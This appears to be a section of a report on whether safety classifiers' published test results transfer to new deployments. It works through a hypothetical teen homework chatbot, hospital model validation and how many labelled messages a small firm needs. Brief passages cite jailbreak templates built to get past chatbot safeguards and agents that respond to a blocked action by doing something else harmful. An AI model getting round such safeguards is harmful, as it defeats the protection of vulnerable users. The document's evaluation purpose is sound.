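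## Do providers' test results carry over to new uses?

Under the default rule, the deployer is responsible for any difference between its product and the provider's test conditions. How much work this creates depends on how much those differences change the classifier's errors. Some test results carry over almost unchanged and others get much worse, and a deployer can rarely tell from the published score which will happen. The provider's test is therefore worth demanding, but the homework firm also has reason to run its own instead of copying the error rates from the model card.

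### How a correct result can mislead

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is tested on and the data it processes in use. One form is a change in prevalence. If harmful messages are rarer in use than in the test, precision falls. The harmful messages can also differ from those in the test, which changes the miss rate.

Suppose a provider tests a classifier on messages about self-harm, of which 80% state an intention plainly and 20% only hint at one. The classifier misses 5% of the plain statements and 40% of the hints. Its overall miss rate depends on how common each kind is:

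miss rate = (share of plain statements × 5%) + (share of hints × 40%)

In the provider's test this gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. If 70% of the worrying messages at the homework firm are hints, it gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%. The second figure is higher because the students hint more often than the people who wrote the test. The provider measured correctly, and the classifier is no worse at either kind of message.

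The format of the material a classifier checks can matter as much as the wording. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email. General-purpose language models did significantly better than specialised safety classifiers on all three test sets. The paper suggests this is partly because developers train and validate many classifiers on single prompts or short chats, while agents' records are long. The general-purpose models may also be better at following instructions for an unfamiliar task.

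In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran two small tests of Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations in a set of 60 agent actions, but only 54% of the instructions that an attacker wanted an agent to follow. Its false alarm rates were 9% and 10%. The second test had only 35 harmful instructions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Ray also left out the conversation surrounding these instructions, and that context might have helped the classifier detect them. Ray argues that detection dropped because a policy about harmful content covers only part of what an agent shouldn't do.

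The miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%, while the false alarm rate held steady. This should worry deployers, because false alarms are the easy errors to notice, since users complain about them. A deployer who watched only false alarms would have had no sign that misses had increased.

### When the test is in the training data

Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* examined ten classifiers for signs of contamination, which is when a developer trains a classifier on items from a public test. The study used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

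These scores count harmful and harmless prompts together, which makes results on the two sets hard to compare. The public set contained about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10. A classifier that hardly ever flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it is equally bad at finding harm in both. How many harmful prompts each classifier caught can be estimated from the study's other figures, but only as a range, because Young doesn't report separate results for the ten new harmless prompts.

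| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama-Guard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points almost disappears, because the classifier caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is real, and it caught fewer of the new harmful prompts than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did. But the classifier with the smallest gap isn't necessarily the best, because Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets.

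The rows in the study's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, because they include 610 harmless prompts instead of the stated 510. The table lists 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, but another table counts only 100. Young probably left out that collection's 100 harmless prompts, and the estimates above assume this.

Even Qwen3Guard-8B's drop doesn't prove contamination. The drop is much too large to be due to chance, even with a margin of error of about 8 points for a set of 145 prompts. But the new prompts contain different kinds of request from the public ones, and Young acknowledges choosing styles that seemed likely to get past classifiers. A classifier that had never seen the public prompts might also have done worse on the new ones, and Young accepts that distribution shift could be the cause. A better test for contamination would compare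 public prompts with new ones of the same kinds and difficulty. The homework firm can learn very little from this study about its own use, because only ten of the new prompts concerned mental health crises.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The classifier protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that appeared after its release. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. The score may also have dropped because the two benchmarks test different tasks. A model that is good at spotting attempts to manipulate a chatbot won't necessarily flag a plain request for something harmful. JailbreakBench is the unseen test here but one of the public collections in Young's study, so a benchmark can be new to one classifier and familiar to another.

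### Teenagers, specialist fields and other languages

In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the test that comes closest to the homework firm's situation. They collected 344 chatbot conversations from 15 people aged 13 to 21 in the United States and added many simulated ones. They divided the conversations into short exchanges and labelled each for risks to young people, from self-harm to relying too heavily on a chatbot for relationship advice. The test set had 2,921 exchanges, 1,852 of them risky. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

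| Classifier | Risky exchanges caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 6% |
| Aegis | 45% | 12% |
| Aegis, given the youth policy | 66% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 21% |

Many of the risks, such as bad relationship advice, fall outside the policies of OpenAI's and Meta's classifiers, so the first two rows don't mean that these classifiers miss more than nine in ten messages about self-harm. A firm that wanted to catch the excluded risks would have to choose another classifier or, as with Aegis, supply a policy that covers them. The policy raised Aegis's detection rate by 21 percentage points but nearly doubled its false alarm rate.

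The 89% result for YouthSafe, the classifier that Yu and colleagues built, also needs checking elsewhere, because they trained and tested it on exchanges from the same 15 people and the same method of simulation. If its false alarm rate carried over, the homework firm would get about 21,000 false flags a day from 99,900 acceptable messages, ten times as many as in the earlier example. The firm would also have to test YouthSafe on students' messages alone, because the exchanges in this test include the chatbot's replies.

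A specialist field can change which product looks best. In *Poly-Guard*'s tests on guidance for medical education, Llama Guard 4 caught an average of 17% of violations, while the smaller version of its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, caught 44%. The older model may flag more of everything, since it labelled only 64% of harmless prompts correctly in Young's study. Even so, a medical school could not have safely assumed that the newest model would catch the most violations.

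English scores can be a poor guide to other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models did best in English. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 in English, and the paper calls such results a "deceptive ceiling". The technical report for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a newer multilingual classifier, offers the explanation that a classifier may understand a language well but have had no practice at separating harmful from harmless messages in it. The developers therefore also tested their model on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages, from a source separate from their training data. Both collections are translations from English, though, so neither is likely to contain much of the slang that teenagers use in those languages.

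*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds validated only in English produce less reliable decisions in languages with less training data, with no sign that anything is wrong. The threshold rule depends on accurate probabilities, so a firm could apply it correctly and still protect some students much less than others. A low false alarm rate in a language wouldn't show that the classifier works there, because a classifier that flags almost nothing also has few false alarms. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual classifiers, therefore highlights the best false alarm rates only among those that catch at least half of the unsafe content.

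However, a gap in the training data doesn't always cause failure. IBM's English-only Granite Guardian did well on a benchmark that included four other European languages. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained without any examples from four topics. On three of them, it did about as well as a classifier trained on every topic. Its accuracy clearly dropped only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. If a provider leaves topics out of the training data, a deployer can't predict which of them the classifier will handle badly.

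### Training classifiers to transfer

Some developers now train classifiers specifically to cope with new formats. *UniGuard* trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, presenting the same examples as prompts, answers, longer conversations and records of one or more agents. The researchers trained the model to recognise an example whatever its format, and penalised it for being more confident in one format than its results in the others justified. They then tested it on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training data. The table gives F1 scores.

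| Test | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Qwen3Guard-0.6B before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (long records of agents) | 7.3 | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (unfamiliar policies) | 59.5 | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (unfamiliar policies) | 13.2 | 56.7 | 74.9 |
| Average of eight standard tests | – | 78.4 | 78.0 |

The bottom row matters most to a deployer reading model cards. The training made a large difference on the unfamiliar tests but almost none on the standard ones, the kind providers usually publish. Two classifiers can therefore have nearly identical published scores even though only one handles new formats. A provider could help by publishing results for at least one test deliberately unlike the classifier's training data.

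Even so, a specialised classifier can be better at its own job. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, far above UniGuard's 64.8, but only 7.1 on the agents' records. *UniGuard* also makes no claim about entirely new kinds of harm, and much of the model's training data is artificial. The homework firm's classifier would read ordinary chat messages, so being able to handle agents' records would help it little. The firm needs a classifier that interprets teenagers' messages correctly, which these tests did not measure.

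In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried using another model to predict where a deployer's classifier would fail. They did this at Microsoft, for services where privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages. They first ran three classifiers on 13 public datasets. On average, Qwen3Guard-8B missed 46% of the items it should have flagged, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49%, and a small version of Granite Guardian missed 59%. Several datasets consisted of hidden instructions to AI systems, which the classifiers were not mainly designed to find, so they would probably miss a smaller share in ordinary moderation.

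The researchers then asked other models to judge whether each decision was correct, using labelled examples only from the remaining datasets. Someone who assumed Granite Guardian was always right would have been correct 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, with ten examples, was correct 84% of the time. But the smaller models that produced probabilities were still poorly calibrated on new data, with an average gap of at least 20 percentage points between the predicted and actual rates of correct decisions. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to decide which verdicts need a second look, and not to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy.

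### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has had the same problem for longer. Epic, which makes hospital record-keeping software, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

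Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. Bielick and colleagues cite an external validation that found only 0.63. At that level, if the model scored 100 pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, it would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 63 pairs, instead of the 76 to 83 that Epic's figures implied. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence or the choice of threshold, so the drop means the model was worse at telling patients with sepsis from those without.

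Later research found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The independent average would therefore have misled some hospitals as badly as Epic's figures misled others. A hospital could only tell which figure was wrong for it by testing the model locally, which many don't do.

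But Epic's result for its model that predicts unplanned readmissions did carry over. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 at one site, and the same review found 0.70 across five studies, although three of them had a significant risk of bias. Epic has also improved the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The study still found large differences between institutions, low precision and many alerts, and it advises hospitals to validate the model themselves.

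Test results can also become inaccurate over time, even in the place where they were once correct. Bielick and colleagues describe a study that followed four medical models for two and a half years, as their performance gradually declined because the patients changed. These studies give the homework firm a reason to keep testing, but it can't use them to predict how large a drop to expect, because medical records are very different from students' messages.

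### Parts that pass separately and fail together

A classifier can keep the same error rates in a new product and still fail to protect users, because other parts of the product affect its input and how its output is used. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot for employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. Another model then writes a response to the crisis, and the system files a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. This could happen even if the database, the classifier and the language model had each passed its own test.

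Neumann and Singh argue that such failures are hard to trace because several organisations supply the parts and usually none of them can see the whole system. They want complete systems to be tested in addition to models. Their paper doesn't measure how often parts fail in combination.

In Ray's experiments, an agent faced 389 attempted attacks with and without a classifier that could block its actions. For a cautious classifier, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For a less cautious one, the figures were 29 and 22, so it seemed to cause almost as many successful attacks as it prevented. Ray explains that an agent may respond to a blocked action by doing something else, which can also be harmful. Some of these differences may be random, because the agent doesn't behave identically every time. But a fixed list of test items can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked,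 because the items don't change when the classifier blocks something. Similarly, a student who sees a helpline banner might reword her next message or stop confiding in the chatbot, and the firm would find out only by testing the whole product with people.

Simpler mismatches can also cause problems. Young tried five classifiers with seven layouts for their instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but the accuracy of a small Google classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. In the main test, two classifiers answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 11% and 14% of their responses. If the homework firm's software looked only for the word "unsafe", it might treat such an answer as permission to continue. Even if the provider warns about unexpected answers, only the firm can check how its software handles them.

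### What the homework firm can learn from a provider's test

A provider's test is most useful to the homework firm when it reports errors separately for each kind of message. In the hypothetical example, the classifier missed 5% of plain statements and 40% of hints. If those rates hold for students, the firm's overall miss rate will be between 5% and 40%, whatever mixture of messages it receives. If the firm wants to miss no more than 10%, the provider's overall figure of 12% would make the classifier look nearly good enough. With the separate rates, the firm can work out that it will meet its limit only if at most one in seven of the worrying messages is a hint. If it expects more hints than that, it can reject the classifier, or ask whether a lower threshold would help, before collecting any messages.

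A bad result on a provider's test is often more informative than a good one. If a classifier misses 30% of plain statements in clear English, the deployer has little reason to expect it to do better with slang and jokes. A miss rate of only 1% is a reason to shortlist the classifier, provided the test items weren't in its training data.

However, the provider can't establish that the two rates hold for these students. Teenagers' hints may look nothing like those in the provider's test, in which case the true miss rate could be above 40%. The provider's test also can't show how the rest of the firm's product affects the result. The firm has to test its own product to answer both questions.

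## Can small deployers carry out meaningful tests?

The homework firm could run a small test in an afternoon, but it would have trouble finding messages to test on. The most important errors are missed messages about self-harm. To count them, the firm needs messages about self-harm, which are rare, private and difficult to label. With a few dozen, the firm can discover that a classifier is bad, but it can't show that the classifier is very good.

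### How many harmful examples a test needs

Suppose the firm follows Microsoft's advice to start with 50 examples, and the classifier catches all 50. The miss rate in the test is zero, but the true miss rate could be higher. If the classifier misses a share *m* of such messages, its chance of catching 50 in a row is (1 − *m*)^50. By the usual convention, the firm can rule out any value of *m* that would give a perfect result less than 5% of the time. The highest value it can't rule out is the solution to:

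(1 − *m*)^50 = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A classifier that misses one student in 17 would get a perfect score on a 50-message test about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of messages gives nearly the same miss rate (3 ÷ 50 = 6%). Both calculations assume that the messages are a random sample of what students write, so 50 rewordings of one sentence would be much weaker evidence.

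Now suppose the classifier catches 45 of the 50, a detection rate of 90%. The true rate *p* could be any value that puts the observed 90% within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.90 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 50)

The detection rates that satisfy this run from about 79% to 96%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. That range is wide but still useful, because it excludes the 31% average miss rate from Meta's own English test of Llama Guard 4.

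The firm can also start from the miss rate it wants to rule out, *t*, and work out how many harmful messages it needs if the classifier misses none of them:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *t*)

For a miss rate of 1%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the firm would have to read about 299,000 randomly chosen messages to find 299 harmful ones.

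| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful messages needed, with no misses | Random messages to read at a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |

These are the smallest tests that would work, and a classifier fails them if it misses a single message. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well below 1%, would still fail the 299-message test 78% of the time. To allow for one miss, the firm would need 473 harmful messages.

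The firm can measure false alarms much more precisely with the 1,000 ordinary messages suggested earlier. If the classifier flags 20 of them, the true false alarm rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%.

### What it would cost to find and label them

The homework chatbot receives 299,000 messages in three days, so the harmful messages exist. But somebody has to read the rest to find them.

Payments in two research projects give a rough idea of the cost. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) paid people on the recruitment site Prolific $16 an hour to answer a survey for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), researchers paid people who build AI applications about $45 for an hour's interview. A clinician would probably cost more than either. The table assumes that two people read every message and that each spends a minute on it.

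| Messages to label | Hours of work | Cost at $16 an hour | Cost at $45 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful messages | 1.7 | $27 | $75 |
| 299 harmful messages | 10 | $159 | $449 |
| 299 harmful messages in each of 5 categories and 3 languages | 150 | $2,392 | $6,728 |
| 299,000 random messages | 9,967 | $159,467 | $448,500 |

Labelling costs little once the firm has the right messages, but finding them by reading at random would take about as many hours as all five employees work in a year. One person skimming each message in five seconds could finish in about 415 hours, for around $6,600 at the lower wage, but would probably miss many of the hints.

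Reading messages at random becomes impractical when the firm wants separate results for each category and language. If a fifth of harmful messages are about self-harm and a tenth of students write in Spanish, only one message in 50,000 would be a Spanish message about self-harm. To collect 299 of them, the firm would need about 15 million messages, or five months of traffic. Software could pick out the Spanish messages, but that would still leave 1.5 million to read.

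Running more tests would also make the firm more likely to get a perfect score by luck. If the classifier missed 1% of harmful messages in all fifteen combinations of category and language, the firm would have about a 53% chance of seeing a perfect score in at least one of them. A small firm would face the same odds even where the law excuses it from some paperwork.

### Cheaper samples and what they leave out

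The firm could use targeted sampling instead of reading messages at random. It would then read the messages most likely to be harmful, such as the unflagged ones with the highest scores.

In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, the classifier flags 2,088 messages, including 90 harmful ones, and misses ten harmful messages among the 97,912 it doesn't flag. Suppose the firm reads all the flagged messages and the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, and finds six of the ten missed messages. At a minute per message, this takes one person 68 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the whole day's messages.

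The firm now knows of 96 harmful messages, and the classifier caught 90 of them, so the miss rate appears to be about 6% when it is really 10%. The four messages the firm didn't find have low scores, so the classifier was badly wrong about them, and they may be the ones the firm most needs to see.

A standard remedy is to add a random sample of the messages nobody has read. If the firm reads 2,000 of the remaining 95,912, it has a 92% chance of finding no harmful messages. It could then conclude only that at most 0.15% of the remaining messages are harmful, which still allows for 144 harmful messages and a miss rate of more than 60%. Targeted sampling therefore gives a poor estimate of how often failures happen, though it is a good way to collect examples of them.

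A search for words such as "suicide" has a similar weakness because it mostly finds plain statements. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 5% of plain statements but 29.5% of all worrying messages at the homework firm. If the firm tested only messages found by keyword, it would measure a miss rate close to 5%.

The firm could also write its own examples or have a language model write them. It could have 299 synthetic messages within an hour, in any mix of languages and styles, without reading anything private. It would know the intended label of each one, although somebody should check the labels. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes such a check on a dataset for safety classifiers. Two computer science students reviewed 128 items, and one agreed with every label while the other disagreed with one. By contrast, McBain and colleagues' researchers disagreed on 22 of 370 real conversations.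 Their task was different, but items in a prepared dataset may also be clearer than what people write when they are upset.

Synthetic messages can be correctly labeled and still be unrealistic. If the classifier caught all 299, the firm could conclude that the classifier misses less than 1% of messages a language model writes to imitate a distressed teenager, but the true miss rate for students could be many times higher. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) similarly criticizes fixed safety benchmarks for differing from the way people really use chatbots. Generating new messages every term would keep the firm's test from becoming outdated or ending up in a classifier's training data, but the messages would still be imitations.

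A few real messages can help the firm decide how far to trust the synthetic ones. If the classifier missed 1% of the synthetic messages but 10 of 50 real ones (20%), the firm would know that the synthetic test was too easy. It would need permission to use those 50 messages.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best large-scale evidence on whether deployers test AI comes from American hospitals. Many use models to predict risks such as sepsis or missed appointments. Like the homework firm, most rely at least partly on models that another company developed. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has asked hospitals in its technology survey what share of these models they have evaluated on their own patients' data.

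*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis by Paige Nong and co-authors of hospitals' 2023 survey answers. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, repeated the analysis and added results for 2024. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. In 2024, 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias.

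Nong's figures probably leave out hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. The 2023 results for hospitals that tested all or most of their models were very close to hers, at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Including hospitals that tested some or a few raises the 2023 figures to 80% and 73%. The equivalent figures for 2024 were 82% and 74%.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about testing their models for accuracy, 21% when asked about testing for bias, and 18% when asked about monitoring after a model was in use. These answers seem to be part of the same total as the others, which would mean that only about 3% of hospitals reported testing none of their models for accuracy. A hospital may have done a test that the person best informed about its technology doesn't know about, but the staff who rely on the model probably haven't heard the result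 either.

The table from the brief's appendix shows, for each type of hospital, the share of AI-using hospitals in 2024 that had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
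| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a hospital system made much more difference than size did. Small hospitals were only about ten percentage points behind larger ones on testing for accuracy, while independent hospitals were 35 points behind those in a system, up from 22 points in 2023. Hospitals in systems improved from 66% to 76%, and independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their small fall could be due to chance, but they clearly didn't share in the improvement.

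A likely explanation is that a system can employ one team to test a model for all its hospitals, as a shared laboratory could do for homework companies. But independent hospitals may differ in other ways, such as which supplier they use for record-keeping software. Accuracy had been tested by 80% of the leading supplier's customers, compared with 52% of other suppliers' customers, and the brief doesn't separate the effects of supplier and independence.

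Money also seems to affect whether hospitals test AI. Nong and co-authors found that testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. They suggest that hospitals may skip testing because of its cost, because they lack the technical skill or financial incentive, because they believe nobody requires it, or because they don't appreciate the possible harm. In a later poll of 182 hospital leaders, reported in a *Daily Briefing* by Advisory Board (2025), large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their budgets for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. A market-research company ran the poll, so it is weaker evidence than the hospital association's survey.

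The survey may make hospitals look better than they are. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals that didn't respond were more likely to be small, rural and independent. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of similar hospitals that did respond, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals would have trouble finding the provider's test results, let alone checking them.

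The results also depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) included hospitals whose predictive models were not part of their record-keeping software. Of the hospitals it counted, 65.6% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024 and 52.9% for bias. About a third had not tested accuracy, tested bias or monitored performance for most of their models.

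### Why hospitals are a generous comparison

Hospitals have two advantages in testing over a five-person firm that runs a homework chatbot. They employ clinicians who can judge whether a model's warning makes sense, and they routinely record what happened to each patient, so they can compare a sepsis warning with the patient's later diagnosis. The firm has no such records. If a student writes something worrying and then stops using the chatbot, the firm may never learn whether the student was at risk, so it has to rely on someone's reading of the message.

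Hospitals also face more outside pressure. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched in June 2026 a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. Its standards include validating and monitoring safety performance. Small software companies usually have no accreditor to ask them about validation or monitoring.

Even with these advantages, nearly three in ten hospitals did not report testing most of their models for accuracy. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports and didn't measure the quality of their tests. A hospital that compared a model's predictions with a year of records could have given the same answer as one that looked briefly at twenty cases.

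The homework firm can put together a rough test more easily than a hospital can, because it can invent a message about self-harm in seconds, while a realistic patient with months of test results is harder to invent. But the firm still has the problem of making its messages realistic.

Hospitals are now starting to use products that are more like a homework chatbot. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% used generative AI in 2025 and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Most hospitals with a patient chatbot relied only on sources other than the supplier of their records system. The study measured adoption, not testing, so it doesn't show whether testing has kept up. The 2024 data from Everson and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it has. Hospitals that tested and monitored their predictive models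 most thoroughly were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already, so some of the early adopters were hospitals that tested less.

### What a government agency managed

GovTech Singapore, the government technology agency where Goh and colleagues work, shows how much a well-resourced deployer can do. Before releasing two chatbots to the public, the agency tested them with 1,600 basic prompts, each aimed at a single risk. It also combined these prompts with templates that people use to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which produced another 33,600 prompts, or 21 variations on each basic one.

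The team sent prompts to each finished chatbot and looked only at its answers, so the results reflected the chatbot's instructions, documents and filters as well as its language model. They then used another language model to judge whether the chatbot had refused. At a minute per answer, a person would have needed 587 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read one chatbot's answers to the whole set of prompts. The tests revealed problems early enough for the developers to fix them before release.

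The homework firm could copy Goh and colleagues' method more easily than the preparation it requires. They recommend consulting legal, product, technical and compliance teams about which risks to include, and the firm has none of these. They also recommend checking the automated judge against human labels, because every result depends on the judge. They set no general pass mark, and suggest using the first results as a baseline for improvement. This works for a team that can keep improving its product, but a firm that has to decide whether to launch on Monday needs to know how many misses are acceptable.

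The tests also cover less than the number of prompts suggests. The 33,600 variations can show whether disguising a harmful request gets it past the safeguards, but they are all based on the same 1,600 requests. Most importantly, the tests measure how the chatbots respond to people trying to misuse them. A homework firm that ran all 35,200 prompts would learn little about whether its classifier detects a student who is quietly giving up.

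After the pilot, the agency began building a central testing platform so that its product teams would not each have to set up their own tests. If this helps teams inside a government technology agency, it would help a five-person firm even more. The amount of work involved also helps explain why Goh and colleagues are concerned about shifting the burden from model developers.

### What is known about small firms

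No published study seems to have measured how many small firms test the safety classifiers they install, or how well they do it. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of AI testing, often at larger companies.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on matters such as the fairness, privacy and safety of AI products. It found that start-ups have more trouble getting support for this work than large technology companies do. In a 2021 study, people at small businesses and start-ups knew that testing for bias was important, but the pressure to stay in business left little time for it. Practitioners in more recent studies said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to surface-level tests. Most of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, so the review is better evidence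 of why people skip tests than of how often they do.

Smith and colleagues surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs who used generative AI at work or were adding it to products. Only 30% had tested for bias, and 14.2% had deliberately tried to make a system misbehave. About a fifth had taken none of the eight precautions listed in the survey. These percentages combine firms of all sizes, and some respondents may have had no AI product of their own to test.

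In the same survey, 46% of respondents said they or their teams lacked resources or tools, but 77% said it wasn't clear what responsible use involved. The homework firm has this difficulty too, since no provider has told it what miss rate is acceptable. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having deliberately tried to make a system misbehave. Employers that write policies probably differ in other ways, so a policy alone might not have this effect, but writing one would cost a small firm very little.

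Smith and colleagues also interviewed 25 product managers. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with AI risks. A five-person firm has no other team to rely on, but it can wrongly assume that its provider has dealt with them. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), experts from large financial institutions said that smaller institutions might have less capacity to develop or adapt AI themselves and might depend more on vendors. This account is second-hand, because the researchers didn't interview people at the smaller institutions.

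General business surveys are less helpful, because most businesses use AI without building it into a product. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, surveyed nearly 700 British firms and found that more than half used AI. Most relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and only about one in ten had a system tailored to their own operations. The homework firm is therefore unusual among small businesses.

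The Australian government's National AI Centre reports in *AI adoption insights* that about half of businesses using AI check its output before it affects customers. That is sensible for a company that uses AI to draft letters, but the homework firm can't have a person approve 100,000 verdicts a day, so it needs to know the classifier's error rates in advance.

Britain's Federation of Small Businesses wants the government to make information about AI models more readily available and to define who is culpable for AI's mistakes, according to National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*. With better information from providers, a small firm could reject some classifiers before spending time testing them, though it would still need to run a local test on any it planned to use.

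### How much of the work AI can do

People who want deployers to do the testing can reply that five people with good AI software can now do what once took a department. An AI agent can write thousands of test messages, send them to a classifier, count the errors and draft a report. Goh and colleagues list several open-source tools for automated testing, including Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute. *aiXamine* (2025) observes that organisations often lack the resources or expertise to test language models thoroughly, and presents an automated platform for testing the models' safety and security.

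A small firm can't afford to have people read every message its classifier let through, but a language model can narrow down which ones they need to read. Suppose the homework firm asks a strong model to check the 97,912 messages that its classifier let through in a day. If the model flags nine of the ten harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the firm will have 988 messages to read. At a minute each, that would take about 16 hours, compared with more than 1,600 hours to read them all.

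However, the firm would be relying on the language model to find the messages the classifier had missed. The classifier may have missed these ten because they were ambiguous or used unfamiliar slang, and the language model might miss them for the same reasons. If it found only three, the firm would know of 93 harmful messages and calculate a miss rate of 3%, less than a third of the true rate.

Only labelled local examples can show whether this is happening. If the language model catches 45 of 50 real messages that people have labelled as harmful, its true detection rate is between 79% and 96%. Running it on a million more unlabelled messages won't narrow that range. The number of human labels still limits what the firm can know, but each label is now more useful because it helps check a system that can process every message.

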